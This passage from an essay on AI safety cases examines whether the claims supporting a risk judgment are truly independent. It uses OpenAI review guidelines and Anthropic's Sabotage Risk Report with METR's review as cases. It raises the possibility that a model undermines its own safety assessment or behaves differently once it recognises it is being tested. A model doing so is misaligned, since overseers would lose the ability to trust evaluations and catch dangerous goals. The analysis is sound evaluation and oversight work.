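Published templates don't always deal with this problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes arguments from independent layers of assurance and from multiple independent safeguards, so anyone who uses these arguments has to show that the layers or safeguards are in fact independent. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer different methods of calculating confidence depending on how independent and diverse the supporting claims are.

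OpenAI's guidelines also require another team member to write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and allow each senior reviewer to veto the training run, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The vetoes work like the "either" rule, but the reviewers all assess the same safety case, so they could all miss a fault that doesn't show up in it.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, comes close to a two-legged argument. One claim is that Anthropic's usual training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals of its own, based partly on experience with earlier models. Another is that the company's assessment of this model found no evidence of such goals. That assessment drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of pilot use and external testing, according to METR's full review (2026). The two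 claims may share a weakness, because a fault that the company's assessments tend to miss could have gone unnoticed in the earlier models too.

A third claim, that the model couldn't have undermined the assessment, defends an assumption the assessment depends on rather than adding separate support for its conclusion. METR's main disagreement was about this assumption, because METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

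METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, though not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is additional evidence with a different weakness. It doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use, but it would miss any serious harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also didn't have this record when it had to decide whether to release the model.
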